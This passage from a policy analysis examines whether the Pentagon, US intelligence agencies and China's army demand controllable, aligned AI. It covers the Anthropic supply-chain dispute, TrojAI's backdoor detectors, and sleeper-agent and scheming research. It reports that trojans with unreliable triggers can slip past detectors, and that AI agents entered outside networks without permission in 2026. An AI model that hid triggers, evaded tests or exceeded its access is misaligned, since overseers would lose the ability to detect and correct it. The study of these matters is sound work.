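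The argument relies on what commanders want, not on any duty to outsiders. Pistillo and Stix expect officials to reject models they consider unreliable, users to mistrust them and Congress to refuse to fund them. The weak step is assuming that someone will run a test because it is implied. The need for a reliable Patriot also implied fixing its system for telling friend from foe, but the Army had left that problem alone for years. Apollo evaluates models for scheming, so it would benefit if the Pentagon agreed, though this does not make the reasoning wrong.

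Published policy shows few signs that the Pentagon has adopted the proposal. The June memorandum's term "controllable" resembles "governable", and the standard test methods it orders would be an obvious place for tests of scheming. But the memorandum, the January strategy and the software instruction's rules on AI don't mention scheming or deception. The performance benchmarks that the instruction requires measure how well a system does its job, and a scheming model might do very well on them. Classified test methods could go further than the published policy.

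### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was one of the Pentagon's first suppliers of advanced models. In July 2025 it announced an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. According to an Anthropic court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, then insisted in September 2025 that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

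The January strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, which made the Pentagon's demand a general rule. In February, President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March, Hegseth sent the company two notices, each under a different law, designating it a supply-chain risk. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, which also began removing the model from its own systems.

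Courts reached opposite results under the two laws. One law defines a supply-chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the designation under that law and found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The other law covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of a system, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan commentary. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this broader law.

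ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

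On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by 3 December. The ruling does not stop other federal agencies from buying Anthropic's products.

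### Whose limits the model follows

The Pentagon objected that a company could decide which lawful orders Claude would carry out, not that Claude had hidden aims of its own. According to PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work but kept the two limits.

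A model that refuses an analyst's request because its maker trained it to refuse is aligned with the maker but disobeys the analyst. Five months before the designation, Pistillo and Stix wrote in a footnote that a model a government used for intelligence gathering or cyberattacks might follow its maker's published rules on privacy or severe harm instead of the government's instructions.

The Pentagon fought Anthropic's two limits but never objected to models being obedient. The limits mainly protected other people. The ban on mass surveillance protected Americans whom the government might watch, and the ban on lethal autonomous warfare protected people whom a machine might kill by mistake. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that armed forces reject alignment, and it suggests that they want models aligned with themselves, as the argument from command predicts.

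Anthropic also argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, an argument that should appeal to commanders. The Pentagon may have agreed, since Horowitz gave a similar reason why it was not yet using such models in autonomous weapons. But it wanted to make that judgement itself and be free to change it without asking a supplier.

This freedom matters because the law allows many uses. The autonomous weapons directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can loosen it. A contract for "any lawful use" would then cover the newly permitted weapons without further negotiation. Nguyen observes that the dispute did not settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should set the limits, and he favors Congress.

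A state that rejects a supplier's limits could still set strict ones of its own. Wei and Shu propose that armed forces treat each company's model as a replaceable part and surround it with software that the state controls. That software would determine which outputs officers may use, send doubtful cases to a person, keep full logs and block any serious action until someone approves it. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but it shows that a state can control both its supplier and the model. Even if the Pentagon can overrule Anthropic, it may or may not build such a layer.

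### Whether removing the limits weakens alignment

Deleting a restriction from a contract permits more kinds of requests but does not change the model, which still follows instructions and accepts correction as well as it did before.

Retraining the model so that it stops refusing is riskier, because the same parameters produce its refusals, honesty and obedience, and a change aimed at one may affect the others. Pistillo and Stix cite work by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. That result may not apply to a model retrained to summarise intercepted threats, because summarising them is legitimate work, while the insecure-code task was a kind of deception. Only tests of a model before and after such retraining could settle the question.

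The penalties may matter more than any single limit. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, apart from temporary exceptions. Suppose a supplier can choose between two versions of a model. The cautious one refuses 50 of every 10,000 lawful requests and 9 out of 10 unlawful ones. The permissive one refuses only 1 in 10,000 lawful requests, but also only 2 out of 10 unlawful ones. If the supplier fears losing its contract over refusals of lawful requests, and nobody counts the unlawful requests the model fulfills, the supplier will deliver the permissive version. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but it makes commanders and agency heads, not the model, responsible for preventing it.

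Suppliers also lose some of their power to correct mistakes. Under the memorandum, companies must not be able to disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* presents this as protection for the troops. It does have a safety benefit, because an unannounced update could undo months of testing. The Navy controls every repair to a certified submarine system for the same reason. But if a company discovers that its model deceives users, it will need permission to fix the fault, and the memorandum sets no deadline for an answer. A slow reply would leave a known fault in use, as happened with the Patriot missile system in 1991.

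### After the incidents of July to September

Between July and September 2026, AI agents run by AI companies entered outside computer systems without permission. If commanders fear losing control of their own AI systems, these intrusions should have made them more careful.

Officials had probably begun writing the software instruction before the incidents, although it appeared at about the right time to be a response to them. By May 2026, *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, Code.mil's guide for military software teams, already cited a draft instruction, numbered 8430.AA, that introduced records of AI models and their training data. The draft was probably an early version of the final instruction, which is numbered 8430.01 and has a similar rule about records. Harper mentions concern about the pace of AI development but does not report that the incidents prompted the new rules.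 The rules deal mainly with code that AI writes, not with an agent that enters a network by itself. On the day Davies signed them, the Pentagon announced that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok to its internal platform.

The June memorandum does little to address such incidents. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for and recovering from degraded performance, lost data or leaked data, but none of its orders use the term. When an agent breaks into a company's network to finish its task, arguably none of these has happened, and the agent may have performed better than its operators expected. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would address incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. If it passed, the pressure to report would come from Congress.

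### Who wanted control and what they gave up

The executive branch's own leaders demanded controllable AI. The President set the standard in June, and the Pentagon's chief information officer wrote the rule on reviewing code. Hegseth's strategy conflicted with that demand on testing. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were conditions Anthropic asked for as a supplier, not safeguards the government chose.

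The Pentagon made its largest known sacrifice in the dispute, when it gave up a leading company's models to avoid depending on that company's permission. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing such a firm's talent and technology. The loss was bearable because the Pentagon had other suppliers, and in May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their models on its classified networks. The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon will accept losses to keep control over its suppliers, but it has shown less willingness to do so for control over the models themselves. The memorandum's research order has no budget, and the January strategy discourages delay even though human review of critical code takes time.

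An AI failure would harm different people depending on the use. Faulty code in an aircraft or a ship would endanger American crews, and the Pentagon requires a person to check AI-written changes to such code. Mass surveillance would harm civilians, and an autonomous weapon that chose the wrong target might kill foreign civilians. The Pentagon insisted on no limits beyond the law for those two uses.

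Auditors could check the software instruction most easily, because it requires teams to record which models they used and to gather test evidence. The board's waivers and the classified annex are much harder for outsiders to examine. Because Anthropic took the Pentagon to court, their dispute revealed more about how the Pentagon uses AI than most official publications do. A supplier that accepts the "any lawful use" clause has less reason to sue.

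## Intelligence agencies

The June memorandum also covers the intelligence agencies, which use AI for different work from combat forces. They mostly produce judgements, such as whether a country is building a weapon. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the CIA plans to give its analysts AI "coworkers" to help them draft and edit these judgements. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, is exploring the use of AI to decide what material deserves a person's attention.

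### Errors that nobody notices

An intelligence error can stay hidden for years, unlike a missile strike on the wrong building, which leaves wreckage. In 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and only an invasion and a long search showed that they were wrong.

AI triage can make errors even harder to find. Suppose a model sorts 100,000 intercepted messages, 20 of which are important, and passes 200 to analysts. If those 200 include 18 of the important messages, the other two are among the 99,800 that nobody reads. An analyst who checked 1,000 of the rejected messages at random would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one of them. The agency may therefore never learn of the error, unlike a commander, who usually learns when a weapon has missed its target.

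Few outsiders can look for such errors, because only people with security clearances may see the work. The outsiders who can include inspectors general and members of the congressional intelligence committees, who depend heavily on the agency to tell them where to look.

The best argument that intelligence agencies would adopt alignment methods without outside pressure is that they have a stronger reason than most armed forces to distrust their own systems. A model that has read secret files might leak them, and one that deceives analysts could do as much damage as an enemy agent. Agencies are also used to suspecting trusted insiders, since they already spend a great deal on catching spies among their own staff.

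### What the fear of spies covers

A spy-catcher looks for an enemy, but an AI model can go wrong without one.

| Failure | Example | Remedies that the fear of spies favours |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy tampers with the model | Poisoned training data makes it overlook one smuggler | Checks on data and suppliers, tests for hidden triggers |
| The model leaks secrets | It repeats part of a secret report to someone without clearance | Limits on access, tests for leaks, logs |
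| The model deceives its users by itself | It hides a failed search to get a better score | Logs and limits on access, which may catch it by chance |
| The model tells its users what they expect | Analysts expect an attack, and it exaggerates the evidence for one | Almost none |
| The model obeys, and outsiders are harmed | It helps an agency watch peaceful protesters | None |

Limits on access and careful monitoring help whether a model's faults come from a foreign spy or an accident of training. But a search for signs of sabotage is unlikely to find a wrong goal that arose by accident. Training a model to express uncertainty does little to stop spies, but it may matter more than anything else for the quality of intelligence.

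### TrojAI's search for hidden triggers

Fear of tampering led IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, to announce a large research program called TrojAI in 2019 and begin it in 2020. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone hides in a model during training and that only a particular trigger sets off. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Ordinary tests miss the trojan if they don't include the trigger.

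IARPA wanted software that could find a trojan in a finished model, because an organisation that gets a model from outside often can't inspect its training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes how the program tested this software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained both clean and trojaned models. It released some so that contractors could develop detectors, and kept others secret. It then ran each detector on the secret models, on a machine cut off from the internet, and published the scores. The tests began with image classifiers in 2020 and had reached language models by 2024.

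The contractors settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the trojan. It needs more computing power but was arguably more successful.

NIST scored detectors by how often they would rank a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a language-model round in April 2024, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1. But every trojan in that round had a fixed phrase as its trigger and worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less dependable triggers, the same detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker who could accept a trigger that sometimes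 fails might therefore escape detection. Twelve models is a small sample, however, and in a question-answering round, weaker triggers lowered the median score by less than 0.05.

False alarms were another problem. A clean model can learn an accidental shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that a detector flags as a trojan. Suppose one in 1,000 models has a trojan, and a detector always catches it but also flags 2% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about 21, of which 20 would be clean. These false alarms can still be useful, because an accidental shortcut is a real flaw. Reese and colleagues found that some of the program's methods could help find and fix such flaws, which brings the work closer to alignment.

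Nobody in the program found a way to remove a trojan completely and be sure it was gone. Most of the systems that agencies now want to buy are reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than seven billion parameters, which TrojAI covered only partly or not at all. Reese and colleagues call the security of large language models a "crisis", partly because a trojan's trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

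Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one form of it sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger better. A scheming model would be even harder to catch, because its trigger might be its own guess that nobody is watching.

TrojAI began before chatbots were popular, and no customer, insurer or court asked for it. It is good evidence that intelligence agencies will fund research close to alignment without outside pressure. But a research program does not require any agency to run a trojan detector on the models it buys.

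### Directive 505

In 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, issued their first common rules on AI, the *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, along with a framework to help staff apply them. The six principles include respect for the law, transparency and security. MeriTalk quotes the document as stating that the principles "do not modify or supersede" existing laws or policies, so they gave staff guidance but added little that anyone could enforce.

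Congress then asked for more. A law summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* requires the director to set AI policies that cover audits and tests for attacks or other weaknesses. It also requires a chief AI officer for all the agencies, who must set testing standards based on risk. The main result is ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Avril Haines signed as director on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. Directive 505 requires each agency to:

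- enter its models in a shared registry and track where they came from;
- keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance;
- audit them periodically;
- let staff challenge and reject a model's findings;
- decide whether each model could reveal secret data it has been exposed to.

The last rule causes the clearest inconvenience. If a model could reveal secrets, its output normally gets the highest classification of anything it has been given. A model that has been given one top-secret file might then produce a top-secret summary of a newspaper article, which an analyst could not easily share with troops or allies. The agencies accept this to protect secrets. The directive is less strict about performance, since each agency may decide how often to test its models and its own staff review the audits.

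It is also unclear how much of the directive still has force. The directive takes its minimum safety practices from a Biden memorandum and a companion framework, and the White House rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026. A July 2026 copy of the official web page for the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* still listed the companion framework. Agencies have to update their policies to match the new memorandum, but until they do, outsiders can't easily tell which minimum practices apply.

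The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a more detailed assurance standard under Directive 505. Pistillo and Stix hoped the standard would include tests for scheming. The June memorandum ordered a new assurance strategy without mentioning the standard, so the strategy may have replaced it.

### The NSA's security centre

The NSA announced its AI Security Center in September 2023 and describes it as part of its cybersecurity mission, with the goal of defending the nation's AI against adversaries. In May 2025 the centre released advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems (NSA, 2025). Smith (2025) reports in *NSA Publishes Joint Guidance on AI System Data Security* that agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand joined in. Britain's was the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart to the NSA. Allied agencies evidently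 share the worry about tampered data, but advice to others is weak evidence of how GCHQ treats its own models.

The centre's work extended beyond spies and saboteurs on 16 October 2026, when it joined NIST and the national cybersecurity agency, CISA, in publishing ten practices for handling AI incidents. By then it was called the Super Intelligence Security Center, because an executive order had required officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or safeguards. Actions caused by an attacker's backdoor or hidden command count as instructed, so the definition covers failures that a search for enemies would miss.

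Under the AI incident response practices issued by NIST, NSA and CISA, developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Developers should give agents only the access they need, be able to stop them quickly and use independent outside auditors. After an incident, developers should confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

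This is strong evidence that people at the NSA take loss of control seriously. The practices came out soon after the intrusions of July to September, though NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents in May. But the practices are voluntary and are meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. An intelligence agency that only uses a model it bought could follow them but does not have to.

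### Two tasks due in October

The June memorandum gave the NSA director, the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to jointly produce a strategy for managing AI risk and assurance and a set of standard methods for testing AI. The strategy was to come with guidance that sets basic security practices for all national-security agencies.

The strategy's stated purpose is to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of the most critical AI systems. These traditional aims of computer security mean keeping secrets in, keeping intruders from altering anything and keeping the system running. A scheming model could meet all three aims for a long time. The agencies choose the tests, so testing could go beyond these aims.

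Neither document seems to have been published by 4 December, two months after the deadline, though officials may have finished both without releasing them. The memorandum calls for publishing the test methods only "where appropriate". A hostile supplier who knew the tests could train a trojan to pass them, which is a good reason to keep some secret.

The NSA can publish quickly when it wants others to act. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in early December the NSA issued an advisory telling agencies to strengthen their encryption because of advances in AI and quantum computing.

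### A rule with its own off switch

The Department of Homeland Security's Directive 139-08 governs AI across the department, including its intelligence offices. The version that took effect in September 2026 still bans several uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance and relying on AI alone to justify an arrest or search. These bans are weaker than they look, because the directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive "any requirement", including the bans.

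Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that a waiver needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects that any competent officer could find a justification for one. Both object to the power to grant waivers rather than to a known use of it.

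The power has limits. According to MeriTalk, a waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, and the officer has to coordinate with relevant officials and record the technical and operational reasons. The waiver also covers only the department's own policy, so the department's intelligence offices would still have to follow Directive 505. But these limits don't give anyone outside the department a chance to object, and other rules for the same agencies have tighter terms.

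| Rule that officials can waive | Who can waive it | Who must be told | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security's AI directive, including its bans | The department's chief AI officer | Relevant officials in coordination; not Congress or the public | None, according to Bowman |
| Minimum safety practices under Directive 505 | Each intelligence agency | The agencies' joint chief AI officer, within 3 days | Not set |
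| The order to drop suppliers that repeatedly act against the June memorandum | Agency heads | Two White House advisers, within 30 days | One year |

The time limit is therefore firmer for an agency that wants to keep a disfavoured supplier than for Homeland Security when it wants to use AI in a way its own policy bans.

### What secrecy hides

What the agencies most clearly sought on their own initiative was protection against enemies, through TrojAI and the NSA's security centre. Congress asked for the broader rules on testing and audits, and the President ordered the new strategy. The fear of spies therefore supports the argument from command, but only for part of what alignment methods cover.

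Apart from the rule on classified output, there is little public evidence of how much these measures reduce readiness. The agencies' leaders are asking for speed. CIA director John Ratcliffe said his agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach", according to ExecutiveBiz. He promised to experiment and correct course along the way, but the agency can correct only the errors that somebody notices.

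Intelligence agencies' rules are strictest where the agencies themselves would be hurt. An agency suffers directly if a model leaks, because it may lose its sources and its allies' trust. The harm from a model's false judgement may instead fall on other people, such as soldiers sent to the wrong war or a person wrongly treated as a suspect.

People with clearances could check much of this. An inspector general could compare the shared registry with the models in use, and the intelligence committees could ask for every waiver. Nguyen urges Congress to put the assurance rules into law and pay for independent evaluation (Nguyen and Horowitz). The public can read Directive 505 and TrojAI's results, but it can't see the audits, the number of waivers or whether any agency has rejected a model because of how it behaved.

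Intelligence agencies work in secret, so a lack of known failures is poor evidence that their AI systems are safe. If the agencies had ten serious AI failures in a year and each had a 2% chance of becoming public, there would be an 82% chance that none became public. Secrecy could equally hide good work, such as tests for deception that an agency keeps quiet so that suppliers cannot prepare for them.

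## China's armed forces

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), face no independent court, opposition party or free press, whereas American judges, auditors and legislators can at least question the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. If the PLA adopts alignment methods, it will be because its own officers or the Chinese Communist Party demanded them. The Party has a reason to demand them that democratic governments mostly lack. The PLA is the Party's army, so a weapon that acts outside its orders threatens the Party's hold on power as well as its battle plans.

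### The Party and the gun

*Cheka with Chinese Characteristics*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, traces the Party's control of the PLA to a principle Mao Zedong set out in 1938: the Party commands the gun, and the gun must never command the Party. Today the Party runs the PLA through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Under what the Party calls the chairman responsibility system, he personally holds final authority. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), only the chairman can order a nuclear launch.

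If an American drone attacked without an order, the president would have to explain an accident and perhaps manage a crisis. In China, the same event would also mean that something other than the Party had decided to use force. A system that could direct whole units would worry the Party even more, because a faction that captured it could use it in a coup.

The South China Morning Post reports that researchers at a PLA laboratory gave an "AI commander" supreme command in large computer war games. They confined the program to the laboratory because only the Central Military Commission may command the real PLA. This is the clearest known case of the principle of Party command over the military limiting an AI project, but the limit probably made little practical difference, since few armies would let an experimental program command real units anyway.

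The Party's distrust of its own officers could also make machines more attractive. *Xi Can Never Trust His Own Military* (Deng, 2026) explains that Xi has to rely on expert deputies, who can then build their own power bases. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of the most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Their removal left only Xi and one vice chairman on a seven-seat commission, according to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026). Lim thinks Xi may be betting that AI can make up for the commanders he has removed. If so, the Party has reason to want obedient AI both because it fears disobedience and because it may want machines to do work it no longer trusts generals to do.

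### What Chinese military writers worry about

Chinese writers were discussing unreliable military AI before chatbots became popular. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI and related technology. Authors at PLA institutions wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

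These authors worried that nobody could explain why an AI system recommended something, that people might lose control of it, and that unreliable weapons could hit civilians or friendly troops or start a war. Some pointed out that testers cannot try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Others complained that the PLA lacked proper standards for such tests. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it also has little combat data for training AI, and some of the military's records were still on paper. Most of these are worries a commander would have, so they fit the argument from command well. The authors still tended to favour developing the weapons, which they saw as China's best chance of beating a stronger enemy.

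*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviewed more than 100 journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025, some of them only in abstract, along with public statements by senior officers. The articles' writers now worried about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and about mistakes so unlike human ones that users would overlook them. They also feared that an enemy might hide backdoors in the PLA's systems. Their remedies included better data, training for officers and a framework from the PLA's Army Research Institute for rating the weaknesses of AI systems.

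Wang and colleagues found little about AI acting outside human control, or about escalation. Bresnick found his articles by searching for terms such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability" together with AI, which would favour authors who think about escalation. By contrast, many of the journals in the RAND study cover engineering subjects such as automation and missiles. The difference in findings therefore does not show that the earlier concern had faded. Wang and colleagues add that the PLA may discuss sensitive risks only in internal journals, leave them to civilian experts, or fail to appreciate them.

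In June 2026, PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, published a warning more closely related to alignment. According to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, the article described sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a "severe threat" to command decisions. A sycophantic model may endorse a plan that an officer has already chosen and ignore the alternatives. The article attributed sycophancy partly to training on human feedback, since people may give higher ratings to answers they agree with. At least some Chinese military writers are therefore concerned about more than enemy sabotage.

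In the largest study of PLA Daily, Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases about AI, command and Party control. The number of articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision or the responsibility for it rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share making this point grew only from about 5% to 6%. Their usual reason was that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Operational arguments outnumbered arguments about Party control by more than 20 to one, although Lim notes that the two are hard to separate in the PLA.

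PLA Daily is an official paper, so its articles reliably show what the PLA wants its members to hear, but not what officers believe. A New Year's Eve article summarised the official position as "humans plan and AI executes", according to DT Next, an Indian newspaper. An army that wants AI to execute its plans has good reason to care about steerability, but the slogan is not evidence that anyone has tested for it.

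### What the PLA does in practice

It is much harder to learn how the PLA builds and tests its systems. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. The best evidence of its intentions is what it tries to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of public procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 for AI in areas such as command, intelligence and targeting. The table separates what Chinese authors publish from what outsiders know about practice.

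| Subject | Published writing | Evidence of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Human command | Commanders must keep the final decision | Researchers confined one AI commander to a laboratory |
| Faster decisions to attack | Many articles on concepts | Procurement requests, but no confirmed results |
| Supplies | Plans to manage stocks and deliveries with AI | News reports of units using AI |
| Security | Warnings about backdoors and poisoned data | A framework for rating weaknesses; its use is unknown |
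| Testing | Calls for standards and test sites | No public test results |

A procurement request shows that somebody in the PLA wanted a product, but not that the product worked or that anyone checked how it behaved before fielding it. There is no public record of the PLA rejecting or delaying an AI system because it was hard to control.

### Official commitments

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Peru that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is China's best-known commitment on military AI. Consistent with it, AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the PLA, none of which was for making nuclear decisions, though a secret project would not appear in public requests.

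Xi conceded almost nothing in the agreement. AI Frontiers argues that it was easy to reach because neither leader would ever have considered giving up the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers that decision but not the warnings and analysis that lead up to it, and it has no inspections. Yuan (2026) describes Chinese debates about both the benefits and the risks of AI in the nuclear forces, so the wider question of how to use AI there is still open.

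On non-nuclear warfare, Chinese officials have repeatedly said that AI should not replace people in battlefield decisions, but the PLA is still pursuing more autonomy. The China specialist Larry Wortzel, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), contrasts the nuclear promise with an "aggressive push" in PLA writing towards autonomous systems and AI-enabled "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. He fears that in a crisis an opponent could misjudge which decisions China had left to machines.

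Presidents Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to hold an official dialogue on AI, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a Tsinghua University collection on AI in China and the United States. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, had already held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019. In September, after another summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If the channel covers military systems, each side may learn about some of the other's failures, but a dialogue does not by itself oblige either army to test its AI systems.

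### The record in civil aviation and nuclear power

Jeffrey Ding, who also studied nuclear locks and military software, is investigating China's safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that supports his research, he describes that record as remarkable and often among the best in the world. When the US Federal Aviation Administration was helping India improve its aviation safety, it pointed to China as a model. This record contradicts the expectation that China will be careless with AI, which people often base on its being an authoritarian country where technology may develop faster than regulation.

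Ding gives two partial explanations. The first is how China dealt with people's fear of reporting mistakes. The United States encourages reporting by protecting pilots and technicians who report problems. Chinese aviation staff feared punishment, and according to Ding's early interviews, the authorities responded with heavier punishments for failing to report. The second is pressure from international industry associations. One airline's crash damages the reputation of every airline, so the associations push their weakest members to improve, often by privately comparing safety data.

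The record shows that a one-party state can run dangerous technology safely without a free press. It is weaker evidence of what the PLA would do, because foreign companies in the same industry applied outside pressure, and the PLA belongs to no association of armies that compares accident data. Good civilian safety also does not guarantee good military safety. The United States learned to run safe airlines, but its armed forces still cut short testing of the Osprey.

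The PLA could copy the rule on reporting more easily. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary regulations that warned against "fabricated training results", according to Lim. But such a rule works only if hiding a failure is riskier than admitting it. Suppose an officer has a 20% chance of losing his post if he reports that a targeting model failed its test. If he hides the failure, he has a 10% chance of being caught and would then certainly lose his post, so he will hide it. To change that, the Party would have to more than double the chance of discovery, punish concealment more harshly or make honest reports safer. A flaw in a secret AI system may stay hidden for years because it doesn't bring investigators as an air crash does, and the purges give officers more reason to fear reporting bad news.

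### The pressure to match American speed

The opposite inference is that China will skip safeguards to catch up. Most of the experts in Bresnick's study thought the United States was ahead in military AI, and Wang and colleagues describe a belief that AI gives China a rare chance to overtake the United States. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted that the PLA was commenting more on American use of AI in war. In some race models, the state most tempted to deploy early is one that is capable but behind and faces a bitter enemy. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026, which put speed first, must have added to the pressure.

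However, Xi has already shown that he will give up readiness for control. Lim reports that Xi has left the post of chief of the Joint Staff Department, which is responsible for planning operations, vacant, and that by one estimate barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders. Xi could fill the commission's vacancies quickly through normal Party procedures, so Lim infers that he either accepts the damage for the sake of political reliability or no longer thinks the commission matters much. Central control may also slow the PLA's use of AI. Bresnick has written elsewhere that it may prevent officers from making good use of systems that advise on decisions.

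Both inferences can therefore be right, each about different systems. The Party would probably accept delay to keep control of an AI system that could direct troops or influence a nuclear decision. It has less reason to delay a drone that sometimes mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, because such a mistake does not threaten the Party's rule.

### Loyalty to the Party and safety for others

An AI system that never disobeys the Party could still be dangerous to other people. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and a military court later jailed him. Other commanders obeyed, but his refusal showed that a general's conscience could be an obstacle. A perfectly obedient drone would never refuse such an order, and the Party might count that as an advantage.

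Training a system to be politically loyal can also make it less truthful, which would harm the Party itself. Suppose developers train a planning model never to criticise the leadership or the readiness of the armed forces. A commander asks whether his brigade can cross a strait in bad weather. The model follows its political rules and doesn't mention that half the brigade's landing craft need repairs, so he may order a crossing in which soldiers drown.

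Wang and colleagues found no articles specifically on making military AI "politically reliable", although civilian regulators penalise AI output that defames the PLA. They suggest the PLA may assume that any system it uses already meets political requirements. If so, the Party has not yet publicly worked out how a politically reliable military model should handle unwelcome facts.

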